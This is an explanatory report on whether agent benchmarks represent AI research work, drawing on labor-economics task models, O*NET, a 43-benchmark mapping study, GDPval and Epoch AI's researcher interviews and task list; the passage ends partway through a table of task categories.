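# How well agent benchmarks represent the work of AI research

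## How economists divide jobs into tasks, and what makes a test representative

AI research is the work of making better AI systems. It includes having ideas and writing code, as well as operations and decisions such as keeping a computer cluster running or choosing which experiment gets next month's computing power. AI agents now do part of this work. An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor and a terminal. Developers and outside researchers compare agents using agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks an agent completes.

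Many forecasts of when AI research will run without people extrapolate the trend in benchmark scores, but an agent can score highly on a benchmark while most of a researcher's job goes untested. The research group Epoch AI, in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), contrasts fine-tuning (further training) a small, old language model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. Fine-tuning the model fits easily into a benchmark, but coordinating the projects is very hard to turn into an exercise with an automatic score. Forecasters then extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, which Epoch AI calls streetlighting.

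Finding out how much a benchmark leaves out requires a description of the whole job. Labor economists have long written such descriptions for other purposes, and their method applies fairly well to AI research.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

By the 1990s economists knew that firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. Many called this skill-biased technical change, but the term didn't explain the pattern. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) offered an explanation in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They treated work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object or performing a calculation, and asked which of these a computer could do. Computers of the time could do routine tasks, meaning tasks that a machine can accomplish by following explicit rules. A bookkeeper's sums were routine, but driving through city traffic was not, because people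 can't state the rules they follow when they drive.

In their model, output is Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, where L_R is routine labor, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labor and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labor and computer capital are added together, so an employer can swap one for the other, and when computers get cheaper, the pay for routine work has to fall too. Nonroutine labor multiplies that sum, so more computing makes an hour of nonroutine work more valuable, and workers move toward it.

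American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this account. From the 1970s on, people did less routine work and more analysis and communication, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest. Autor and colleagues estimate that the model explains 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names stayed the same. Likewise, an AI research engineer can keep the same title for years while the work shifts from writing code to checking code that an agent wrote, so any description of the job needs to state the period it covers.

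Autor and colleagues also caution that a machine can take over a person's task without reproducing everything the person does. Cash machines replaced much of what bank tellers did, though they could not check a signature or chat with the customer. Similarly, AI systems may not need to do everything on a list of what human researchers do. Epoch AI points out that they might never need to write a memo of key takeaways if they have other ways of passing on results.

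Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, extended the approach to cover work that did not exist before. Their example is making a shirt, which takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. Either people or capital (machines and software) can do each step. In the model, tasks lie along a line from N − 1 to N, ordered so that labor's advantage over capital grows toward N. Capital does every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I, which takes tasks away from labor (the displacement effect). Inventing new labor-intensive tasks raises N, which gives labor new work (the reinstatement effect). In the simplest version of the model, labor's share of income equals N − I. For example, if the line runs from 0 to 1 and machines do the lowest 0.4, labor receives 60% of income.

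New tasks have mattered a lot in practice. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. As a job changes, a benchmark can become less representative of it even if the benchmark stays the same. For example, agents that write experiment code create the work of reviewing it, and a set of tasks collected before such agents existed will not include that work.

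### Exposure scores

An exposure score rates a job by whether AI could help with each of its tasks. The best-known version comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which used the task lists in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations. It counted a task as exposed if a large language model, or software built on one, could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without loss of quality. Tasks were directly exposed if a chatbot alone would be enough, and fell into a second category if someone would first have to build additional software. Human raters and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, applied the same scheme separately.

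The raters judged about 15% of tasks to be directly exposed, and between 47% and 56% once they allowed for additional software. The main measure counts the software-dependent tasks at half weight. On that measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. Eloundou and colleagues scored each occupation by averaging its tasks, with those that O*NET marks as core counted double. This weighting is crude, and they concede that ignoring finer differences in importance gives odd results, such as a fairly high exposure score for barbers.

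These numbers support only limited conclusions. Exposure is a judgment about saving time, and Eloundou and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the saving helps the worker or replaces them. The labels for direct exposure are also not very reliable. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on them about 81% of the time, but each side marked only about one task in seven as exposed, and two raters who did that at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels was just 0.22. It was much higher, at 0.65, for the broad measure that counts both kinds of exposure in full.

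Exposure was higher in occupations that rely on programming and writing than in those that rely on science and critical thinking. AI researchers need all of these skills, which suggests that exposure may vary within their work and that a single score for the occupation would hide the variation. The ratings assumed the models of early 2023, so the exposure levels are long out of date, but the unevenness within a job is still a reason to assess each task separately.

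Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a list of tasks may leave out tacit skills that a competent worker needs, and that some tasks depend on earlier ones. If the list misdescribes the work, they write, their analysis would largely be invalid. Anyone who applies the method to AI research faces the same problem. For example, a researcher may drop a project on Thursday because of a strange training curve she read on Monday, but reading the curve and dropping the project would appear on a task list as two unrelated items.

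Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) object in *Self-Building Benchmarks* that exposure scores also contain no evidence of performance, because they are assigned without having a model attempt the tasks. They had a language model write practical exams for O*NET tasks and then gave the exams to 13 models. Of the 2,058 core tasks they began with, in business, management and computing occupations, only 149 (7%) allowed a credible exam that a model could take in text alone, without tools. The leading models reached median scores of 65% to 79% on those exams. Agents with tools can attempt far more of these tasks, so a larger share could be tested today. Still, the study shows that a respectable score can rest on a small and unusual part of the work, since tasks that fit into a self-contained text exam are not a random sample of what a manager does.

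### O*NET's structure, and why it is too coarse here

O*NET describes 1,016 occupations, each with its own task statements, which are short descriptions of a duty. The current release of O*NET's *Task Statements* contains 18,838 of them. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so the statements alone cannot be used to compare jobs. To allow comparisons, O*NET links most statements to detailed work activities that several jobs can share. O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) lists 2,087 detailed activities and groups them into 332 intermediate activities, then into a much smaller number of general ones. For example, the detailed activity "Study details of musical compositions" belongs to the intermediate activity "Study details of artistic productions", which belongs to the general activity "Getting Information".

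Each step up to a broader category loses detail about the tasks within it. For example, Eloundou and colleagues found that the detailed activity "executing sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks and an online merchant who e-mails order confirmations. A language model could plausibly e-mail the confirmations but not cash the checks.

O*NET's *Task Ratings* add survey data on how relevant, important and frequent each task is in 911 occupations. The frequency scale has seven steps, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". For one task in a transport occupation, 83% of respondents do it daily and 7% hourly or more, and its mean importance is 4.84. O*NET labels a task core if at least 67% of workers find it relevant and its mean importance is 3.0 or higher, and supplemental otherwise.

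None of these ratings measures hours. A researcher might check a training run every hour, for a minute each time, and write code once a day for five hours. Monitoring would get the higher frequency rating, even though coding would take up far more of the day. Measuring what share of a job a task makes up requires time diaries, activity logs, or at least survey questions about time.

The task statements themselves are the bigger obstacle. The nearest occupation to AI researcher is probably Computer and Information Research Scientists, which had about 40,300 employees in the United States in 2024. O*NET OnLine lists 15 tasks for it. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", and Epoch AI complains that this could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Five of the 15 are about running a department, covering schedules, organizational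 goals, daily operations, staffing and budgets. Another is about maintaining network hardware. None of the tasks, or the 18 detailed work activities listed below them, mentions running an experiment, training a model or preparing data. The main trace of modern AI research is in the software list, which includes PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, under database query tools.

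Such broad categories are reasonable in a database that covers the entire economy, but they make O*NET a poor measure of how well a benchmark represents AI research. A benchmark of small bug fixes and a benchmark of designing large training runs would both match the first task on the list, and each would get credit for one task in 15. Coverage therefore looks better than it is, because a benchmark that tests any part of a category gets credit for all of it. To address this, Epoch AI has proposed a more detailed list of tasks specific to AI research.

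### From a task list to a representative test

Employers faced the problem of unrepresentative tests long before AI developers did. A company that tests applicants has perhaps an afternoon to learn how they would perform over years of work. In 1978, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, set out how an employer could justify such a test. One way was to show content validity, which meant that the test was a "representative sample of the content of the job", such as a typing test for typists. Another was to show construct validity, which suited tests of an underlying trait. The employer had to show that the test measured the trait and that the trait mattered for the job. Most agent benchmarks resemble the typing test, because they consist of pieces of work and people cite them as samples of work.

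The same terms, slightly changed, apply to benchmarks. Task weight is a task's share of a job, usually measured in working time. Coverage is the share of the job's tasks that a benchmark tests at all. Representativeness is how closely the benchmark's mix of tasks, conditions and scoring matches the job's. A benchmark can cover every task and still be unrepresentative, for example if it contains a hundred coding problems and only one problem about what to investigate next.

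A hypothetical job shows how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher splits their time among three tasks, a benchmark tests two of them, and the last column gives an agent's success rate on each task.

| Task | Share of the job | Share of the benchmark | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Monitoring | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Deciding | 20% | 0% | 10% |

Weighted by working time, the agent's success rate on the job is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 57%. Its benchmark score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%. The benchmark overstates the agent's success rate on the job by 20 points, even though nothing is wrong with any single item in it.

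The 20 points come from two separate faults. If the benchmark still covered only coding and monitoring but weighted them in the job's own proportions (five to three), the score would be about 69%. So roughly 8 points come from the wrong mix of tested tasks, and the other 12 from leaving out decisions. Reweighting existing results can fix only the first fault, because fixing the second requires building a test of decision-making.

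An unrepresentative benchmark can distort trends as well as levels. If the agent improves at coding from 80% to 95% and nothing else changes, its benchmark score rises by 13.5 points, to 90.5%, while its success on the job rises by 7.5 points, to 64.5%. If the agent instead improves at deciding from 10% to 60%, its success on the job rises by 10 points and its benchmark score does not change. Someone who followed only the benchmark would see rapid progress in the first case and none in the second, although the second improvement raised success on the job more.

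Coverage in this example is two tasks out of three, or 80% of working time. Both figures are correct, but they can differ much more in a real job, so which one a source uses matters. Working time is also a debatable weight. Deciding takes a fifth of the hours here, but a bad decision can waste the rest, and the Code of Federal Regulations referred to "important aspects of performance" for a similar reason. The 57% figure also doesn't mean that the agent speeds up the researcher by a matching factor. The speedup depends on how the tasks delay one another, which is a question for forecasting models.

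### Working conditions and scoring

So far the example has assumed that an agent succeeds as often on coding at work as it does on a benchmark's coding tasks. This assumption often fails for two reasons unrelated to the choice of tasks. The test may set different working conditions, or it may check less than the job requires. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these problems by proposing that every benchmark report which kind of work it represents, under what conditions the agent does it, what the work has to leave behind for the next person, and which part of that product the score checks.

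A task's conditions include the materials and tools on hand, the role the agent plays and the point in the workflow where it starts. Hua and colleagues give the example of writing an evaluation of a grant application. Working from a prepared dossier is different from working from an entire archive, because whoever prepared the dossier has already chosen the evidence. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, supplies a real software problem and a snapshot of the code at the time, but leaves out code review and deployment. An AI research benchmark would simplify the work in a similar way if it gave the agent a clean dataset, a working cluster and a stated goal, since obtaining these can be much of the job.

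Hua and colleagues' most concrete evidence is about scoring. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the agent must write a script that uploads a given file of user records to cloud storage. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file in the right format arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploads made-up users, one uploads only the first row, and one scrambles every e-mail address. All three passed all six tests, though one additional check was enough to catch them.

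They then read the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type. In 13 of them, a program could alter content that the source data should determine and still pass. One script passed all 14 tests even though it never contacted the ticketing system it was supposed to archive and delivered an empty table. For 11 of the 13 tasks, they reached this conclusion by reading the tests, without running a faulty program against them. The finding also shows only that wrong work could pass, not how often agents submit it.

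Hua and colleagues count an omission as an evaluation gap only if the task's instructions or the benchmark's stated claims call for something that the score ignores. If the missing requirement comes from the wider workplace, such as a manager's sign-off, they treat it as a limit on what the score can support rather than a defect. This distinction is useful for AI research, where readers infer more from most benchmarks than the developers claim.

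In the invented job, weak scoring would add to the earlier error. If some faulty code passes the tests, measured success at coding might be 90% while true success is still 80%. The benchmark score would then rise to 86%, while success on the job would stay at 57%. In general, the gap between the benchmark score and success on the job is the error from the mix of tasks plus the error from conditions and scoring. The second error can also be negative. For example, an agent may do worse in a test than at work if the test leaves out documentation that any employee could look up.

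*Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things*, a 2009 critique from personnel psychology, raises a serious objection to this focus on content. It argues that how closely a test matches a job has little if any bearing on how well the test predicts performance. One reason is that people who do well on one selection test tend to do well on others, so even a test that looks nothing like the job may pick out the right applicants. If AI models' scores are correlated in the same way, a narrow coding benchmark might be good enough to predict how well they do AI research.

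An unrepresentative benchmark might still be good enough for some purposes, such as ranking agents. Suppose a second agent succeeds at 90% of coding, 60% of monitoring and 20% of deciding. It beats the first agent by 10 points on both the benchmark and the job, so the benchmark ranks them correctly. But the benchmark still overstates each agent's success rate on the job by 20 points, which matters for forecasting how much of the work will be left for people. The ranking is also reliable only if agents that are better at one kind of task are better at the others. A third agent that succeeds at 85% of coding, 40% of monitoring and no deciding would beat the first agent on the benchmark, with about 81%, but do worse on the job, with under 55%. A benchmark that omits decisions can't show whether real agents improve at all these tasks together or improve at some at the expense of others.

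## Forty-three agent benchmarks compared with the US labor market

Benchmark developers don't have a table of tasks and weights for real jobs like the one for the invented job. Comparing real benchmarks with real work therefore requires first deciding which jobs the benchmark tasks belong to. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues did this for 43 agent benchmarks in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), comparing them with the whole US labor market. An AI researcher's work is very different from the average American's, so their results don't apply directly to AI research, but much of their method could.

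### How the mapping works

The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. Wang and colleagues included benchmarks in which agents act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some tasks correspond to real work. The set includes SWE-bench and benchmarks for travel planning, online shopping and household activities for robots.

They sorted the tasks with two taxonomies built from O*NET. The first covers work domains. It divides 23 job families, such as Legal and Management, into occupations, and each occupation into its task statements. The second covers what they call skills, although its 41 finest categories are O*NET's general work activities, such as Getting Information. It groups these under four headings: information input, mental processes, work output, and interacting with others.

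GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, assigned the labels. It received a task's written instructions and a list of the taxonomy's branches, and it returned every branch that applied. *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding while ignoring 92% of the US*, a news article about the study in The Decoder, includes a diagram of one example, a task to review and validate how a company has categorized its expenses. The task maps to two job families, business and financial operations and office and administrative support, and to skills ranging from information input to interacting with others. It therefore adds one to the total for each of those families and skills. The totals don't depend on how much of the task is accounting and how much is clerical work, or on which part of the result the benchmark scores.

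Labeling every task would have been expensive, so Wang and colleagues drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added almost no new categories. GPT-5 labeled 10,288 tasks, about 14% of the total, including 300 from most of the large benchmarks. Sampling also kept the results from mostly describing ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop, which together hold about two-thirds of the 72,342 tasks. But a benchmark's influence on the results has nothing to do with how much developers rely on it, so SWE-bench counts for as much as WebShop, a simulated online store.

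The paper contains two accounts of how people checked some of the labels. In the main text, two annotators examined 90 tasks, and agreement was about 91% on domains and 89% on skills. In an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. The reviewers graded labels the model had already chosen, which probably produces more agreement than labeling from scratch would. Most disagreements came from vague instructions. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or as programming. An error rate of around 10% is tolerable because the imbalances in the results are much larger.

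To compare the benchmarks with the economy, Wang and colleagues took each occupation's employment and median salary from government statistics. They multiplied the two to get total pay, which they call capital, and added up the occupations in each job family. Because each occupation uses many skills, such as getting information, they defined a skill's effective employment as the sum over occupations of employment(o) × importance(o, s), where importance(o, s) is O*NET's rating of how much skill s matters in occupation o.

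### Too much programming, too little management

Computer and mathematical work accounts for 8,622 of the 19,179 domain labels, or 45%. Labels outnumber tasks because about three-quarters of the tasks match more than one job family. The table compares the labels with employment shares from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026).

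| Job family | Share of benchmark labels | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45% | 3.4% |
| Office and administrative support | 17% | 11.4% |
| Management | 1.4% or 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Management has two figures because the sources conflict. Wang and colleagues give 1.4% in their text, but *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article about the study, counts 676 management labels, which would be 3.5%. Benchmarks underrepresent management by either figure.

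Wang and colleagues also put computer and mathematical work, which includes programming, at 7.6% of employment, more than twice the 3.4% in Bureau of Labor Statistics data for May 2024. Their chart shows 5.2 million workers in this job family and 11 million in management, a ratio that fits the official shares. The 7.6% may be a share of digital work only, but they don't say so. Benchmarks overrepresent the family by a factor of about 13 using the official figure and about 6 using theirs.

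Some imbalance is inevitable, since software agents can't stock shelves or drive trucks. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues had another language model classify each occupation's tasks as digital or physical. Management was 88% digital, architecture and engineering 71%, and legal work 70%, so physical labor can't explain why benchmarks cover them so little. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to developers favoring work for which they can easily write instructions and check results, which is the streetlighting that Epoch AI criticizes. Office work, by contrast, has a larger share of labels than of jobs.

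The skill labels are concentrated too. Working with Computers received 6,840, and Getting Information is the other most common label. Wang and colleagues stress that the two skills together make up less than 5% of employment, although their figures, 2.4% and 3.1%, add up to 5.5%. Either total is less of a problem than it sounds, because they divide employment among 41 skills. The average skill gets 2.4%, so almost any pair would get about 5%. Importance ratings also make the differences between skills look smaller, because they don't measure hours.

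The finding that benchmarks include little interpersonal work is more convincing, because changing those weights can't make up for missing tasks. According to The Decoder, the benchmarks have no tasks for some management skills, including guiding and motivating subordinates and developing teams.

The benchmarks look much more representative when measured by coverage. Wang and colleagues report that the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of domains (13 of the 23 job families) and 85.4% of skills (35 of 41). But a skill with one task counts as much toward coverage as Working with Computers, which has 6,840, so skill coverage can reach 85% even though the benchmarks include almost no interpersonal work.

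### GDPval, the broadest benchmark

OpenAI's GDPval has the best coverage of any benchmark in the study, with 11 job families and 24 skills. GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, also covers 11 job families. SWE-bench covers three job families and seven skills.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues designed *GDPval* to be broad. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total pay in which at least 60% of the tasks, weighted by O*NET's ratings, were digital. That gave 44 occupations, including software developers, compliance officers and real estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public, and a typical expert needs about seven hours for one. Other experts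 in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one.

GDPval is still not a proportional sample of the economy, because each occupation gets about 30 tasks however many people work in it. Its coverage also depends heavily on how finely you divide the work. By Patwardhan and colleagues' count, the 220 public tasks cover 26 of O*NET's 41 general activities (63%), but only 208 of 1,470 O*NET task statements (14%).

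Models have improved quickly on GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original paper, matched or beat the professionals in 47.6% of comparisons, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, an outside version of the benchmark.

These results apply to work that has clear instructions and ends in a finished product. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require communication between people, proprietary software or a lot of tacit knowledge. They also put the full context in the prompt, whereas workers often have to find out for themselves what needs doing. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. An AI researcher who inherits a half-finished project with poor notes has information more like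 that in the shortened prompts.

Hua and colleagues examined a public GDPval task, which is to create a risk assessment tool for a federal grants office. The expert comparison supports a conclusion about the quality of that document, but not about whether a model can run a grant review, which would also involve using the tool, getting approvals and keeping records. Hua and colleagues' general rule is that a score supports claims only about the part of the work product that was checked.

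### Complexity and autonomy

Two benchmarks can cover the same job family but differ greatly in difficulty. To compare tasks across benchmarks, Wang and colleagues measured each task's complexity as its number of workflow steps. They took recordings of agents at work and automatically grouped low-level actions, such as mouse clicks, into meaningful steps. For example, editing a presentation's layout has complexity 2 because it takes two steps, adjusting the title fonts and switching color themes.

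An agent's autonomy is then the highest task complexity at which its success rate meets a threshold chosen by the user, or max{k : SR(k) ≥ H}, where SR(k) is the success rate on tasks of complexity k and H is the threshold. If H is 80% and an agent succeeds at 85% of four-step tasks but at most 70% of longer tasks, its autonomy level is 4. Someone with a longer task would have to split it up before delegating it. Wang and colleagues use the example of implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm, which their system would break into pieces such as the loop that collects training data.

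In the recordings, success rates fell sharply as tasks became more complex, even in software engineering. Agents had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, including on simple tasks. Most job families had hardly any tasks with more than six steps. The recordings predate March 2026, so the autonomy levels are out of date, but the benchmarks' shortage of complex tasks doesn't depend on which agents attempted them.

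The complexity scale orders tasks roughly correctly, but it is noisy. At complexity 4, Wang and colleagues list writing functions to load and prepare three datasets. At complexity 8, they list trying to find fine-tuning instructions in a model's README file, which most programmers would call easier. An agent that searches clumsily may take extra steps, which makes the task look more complex than it is. As a check, a language model compared pairs of tasks from adjacent levels and judged the higher one more complex in 82.6% of cases. The formula for autonomy also ignores failures at lower levels. An agent that succeeds at 60% of five-step tasks and 81% of eight-step tasks would get an autonomy level of 8.

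Wang and colleagues acknowledge that step counts also leave out how much the steps depend on one another and how much the situation changes during the task. Both matter in research, where an odd result in the third step can make the next ten pointless. The main alternative, used by the evaluation organization METR, is to measure how long a skilled person needs for the task. Wang and colleagues object that this time depends on the person's ability as well as the task's difficulty.

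### Changing the reference job to AI research

Whether 45% is too much programming depends on the job. If 80% of an AI researcher's time went to work that O*NET would file under computer and mathematical occupations, 45% would be too low. So although the benchmarks' mix of work represents the economy badly, it could match AI research fairly well, or at least much better.

Covering many industries also doesn't make a benchmark more representative of AI research. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, matches eight job families, more than SWE-bench, presumably because the competitions use data from many fields. But training a model on medical images is much the same work for a researcher as training one on sales records.

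The gap in interpersonal work probably applies to AI research to some extent, since researchers also supervise, negotiate and explain. Agents might need to do less of this than people do, so the share of a human researcher's week it takes up may be an upper limit on its share of an agent's work.

Applying the method to AI research would require several changes. The taxonomy would have to divide up the research job, because nearly everything of interest falls inside one of the 23 job families. Shares of working time would have to replace headcounts and salaries. Each benchmark would have to be weighted by how much forecasters rely on it, or analyzed separately. Labeling would also have to be more accurate. Confusing law with programming is rare, but a model could easily confuse debugging an experiment with interpreting it, and reviewers would need research experience to catch the mistake.

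Hua and colleagues group work into categories broader than a single task but narrower than a whole occupation. They started with 18,796 O*NET task statements, removed occupations that need little preparation, removed work outside their scope, and clustered 8,372 of the remaining statements into 108 groups. They then used language-model summaries and human review to reduce these groups to 18 work activities that recur across occupations. Eight of these are especially relevant here, and the last column of the table gives hypothetical examples from AI research.

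| Work activity | What it involves | Example in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Drawing a supported finding from evidence | Interpreting a finished experiment |
| Investigation | Reconstructing what happened | Finding out when a training run went wrong |
| Troubleshooting | Diagnosing and fixing a problem | Repairing training code |
| Design | Specifying a plan or product | Planning an experiment |
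| Appraisal | Judging something against a standard | Reviewing a colleague's paper |
| Procedure execution | Following a set procedure | Running a standard evaluation |
| Administration | Managing an organization's resources | Dividing computing power among projects |
| Coordination | Aligning people, timing and dependencies | Scheduling work across teams |

The other ten are inspection, record-keeping, teaching, representation (acting on behalf of a client or organization), creative production, fabrication, advising, emergency response, self-study and rule enforcement. Two reviewers matched all 18 labels correctly once they had the definitions, although the distinction between procedure execution and record-keeping is weak. As an outside check, *The O*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* applies the labels to 5,826 items from ESCO, a European classification of skills and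 occupations, and all but 96 fit one of the 18.

These activities separate kinds of work that a job family groups together. A benchmark of bug fixes would fall mostly under troubleshooting, making it easy to see that it includes no design or administration. But the number of task statements under each activity can't be used as a weight. Analysis has 1,732 and rule enforcement has 30, but these counts reflect how O*NET's writers divided up jobs, not how long anyone spends on them. The categories are also too broad to describe AI research closely. Design includes planning both an hour-long test and a year-long research program, and there is no separate category for choosing which question to pursue.

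Finally, the labels would have to distinguish what a task involves from what its score checks. Hua and colleagues point out that mapping benchmarks directly to occupations treats each task as a single unit. One task in OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark based on US Treasury documents, requires an agent to find old figures for defense spending and compare them after adjusting for inflation. This involves both record-keeping and analysis, but the grader checks only the final number, so an agent that remembered the answer from its training would pass. Labels based on the instructions would count the benchmark as testing both activities. Likewise, if a research task requires an agent to design an experiment but the grader checks only the resulting model's accuracy, an agent can pass with a badly designed experiment that happens to produce a good model.

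## Epoch AI's list of the tasks in AI research

None of these economy-wide taxonomies is detailed enough to divide AI research into its tasks. Epoch AI has tried twice to provide that detail. In 2024 it interviewed eight researchers about their work, and in June 2026 it published a list of more than sixty tasks, each with a rating of how far AI had automated it. The interviews are few and more than two years old, but unlike the newer list, they include evidence about how researchers spend their time.

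### How eight researchers described their work

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for one hour each for *Automation of AI R&D*. Three worked at large industry labs or had done so recently, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Half had experience developing large language models. Owen found them through their publications, existing contacts and referrals, so they are not a random sample.

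The participants described research as a loop in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, builds an experiment, runs it and analyzes the results, which suggest the next hypothesis. Loops also nest inside one another. If an experiment gives a strange result, the researcher has to guess at a cause and test the guess before returning to the original question.

Owen divides the research loop into eight kinds of work. Forming hypotheses includes high-level planning (what to study) and detailed planning (which experiments to run). Building an experiment includes prototype engineering, performance engineering and debugging. A prototype is the simplest version that works. Performance engineering makes an established system run faster or use less memory. Running experiments includes organizing training across many machines and monitoring the runs. The eighth kind is analyzing results. Most participants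 also mentioned communicating with colleagues and studying other people's work.

How much of this work a researcher does depends on the job. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. Two who worked at large scale found it a serious burden, and one of them kept a big spreadsheet of planned training runs and their scheduled times.

Six of the eight participants called planning extremely important, but their descriptions suggest that it takes fairly little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts as debugging. At that rate, a researcher who spent half the week coding would spend 35% of the week debugging.

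The two published accounts of the interviews differ on how seniority affects engineering work. The full report says that senior participants spent less time on engineering as they moved into management. The shorter summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), says that engineering remained a core part of everyone's work as they became more senior. Either way, a junior engineer and a research manager would need different task weights, and eight interviews are too few to estimate either set.

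### Why most expected large effects from agents that could pass the tests

Owen showed the participants two evaluation tasks that were still in development. In the first, an agent had to make a language model's attention mechanism "sparse", then fine-tune the model and measure its performance. The attention mechanism relates parts of a text to one another, and a sparse version makes fewer comparisons. In the second, the agent had to find and fix a timing error in code written with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Owen asked how much of the participants' own work would disappear if an agent could do tasks like these.

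Six of the eight participants expected a substantial effect. Five expected it for implementing well-defined experiments and six for debugging, mainly because of the hours these tasks take. One had spent at least a month implementing different kinds of sparse attention, and estimated that an agent able to do such work would automate 60% of their time. Other descriptions implied that it would save around half of working hours. Three participants thought that help with debugging even fairly easy errors could matter.

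The estimates assume that automating this kind of work would save many hours and that an agent that passes the test can also do the work. The participants were well placed to judge the first assumption. The five who expected large savings from automated experiments thought the sparse attention task represented that work well. Participants were less sure about the CUDA task, because bugs vary so much. The test had a clear, reproducible error, whereas a researcher may face code that runs without an error message but produces wrong numbers.

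The two skeptics thought that passing these tests would change little, because research depends on harder and more open-ended work. One estimated that automating implementation would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The same participant argued that researchers need to write new code themselves to learn which decisions went into it and where to look when something breaks.

The time savings that the optimists expected would be hard to achieve with an unreliable agent. If an agent implements a new architecture and reports that it performed badly, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake. Finding out may take as long as doing the experiment by hand. Three participants also raised the cost of computing power, which a lab might prefer to use for experiments and larger models. Another warned that the hours saved could be a poor measure of the overall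 effect, which might be much larger or smaller.

Participants expected less from the AI systems they thought would really exist by 2029. Two predicted that agents would implement and run experiments from plain-language descriptions by then. Four expected better assistants but few fully automated tasks, and two expected only modest help. One participant considered a 20% to 50% productivity gain from such assistance quite optimistic.

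### The evaluations they wanted

Owen asked participants how they would detect AI speeding up research. Five suggested measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI tools. Three worried that tests of agents working alone might miss real automation, because most of the AI assistance they knew of helped a person do part of a task. The two most optimistic participants preferred agent tests.

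They also wanted the agent tests to be harder to pass by luck. Four suggested varying the difficulty and the codebase within each kind of task, so that one problem that resembled the training data couldn't determine the result. Two wanted more attention to reliability, such as comparing an agent's average performance with its best. One proposed dividing "implement new attention mechanism" into perhaps 15 steps and grading each, which would show progress before any agent could complete the whole task. Three suggested using real bugs, although one pointed out that the published solutions might be in a model's training data.

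Several of their suggestions concerned work that neither evaluation covered. Some of it was time-consuming but perhaps easy to automate, such as "babysitting" training runs, reproducing intermittent errors and curating datasets. Other suggested tasks were harder, such as raising a model's score from 75% to 80% without being told how. One participant proposed working out scaling laws, which predict a large model's performance from small experiments. Another wanted to give a model an error message and ask what to do next.

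These requests could have specified a representative set of tests, but they lacked quantities. Owen therefore recommended measuring researchers' time directly, with screen recordings or similar methods. The 2026 list has many more tasks but still lacks that measurement.

### Six categories, from deciding to communicating

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho wrote Epoch AI's 2026 list after reviewing the literature and brainstorming, with feedback from Owen and others. They describe the list as a first attempt. They published it in a newsletter whose posts, according to Epoch AI, represent only their authors' views.

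The list has six categories that follow the research cycle at a leading AI company. Each category has subcategories, which contain the tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the list to classify what OpenAI's researchers ask agents to do, and this OpenAI paper summarizes each category in a few words. The table lists those summaries next to the closest work from the 2024 interviews.

| Category | What it covers | Closest work in the 2024 interviews |
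|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | High-level planning, allocating computing power |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Detailed planning |
| Build | Code and datasets | Prototype engineering, performance engineering, debugging |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Organizing and monitoring training |
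| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, external work | Analyzing results, studying other work |
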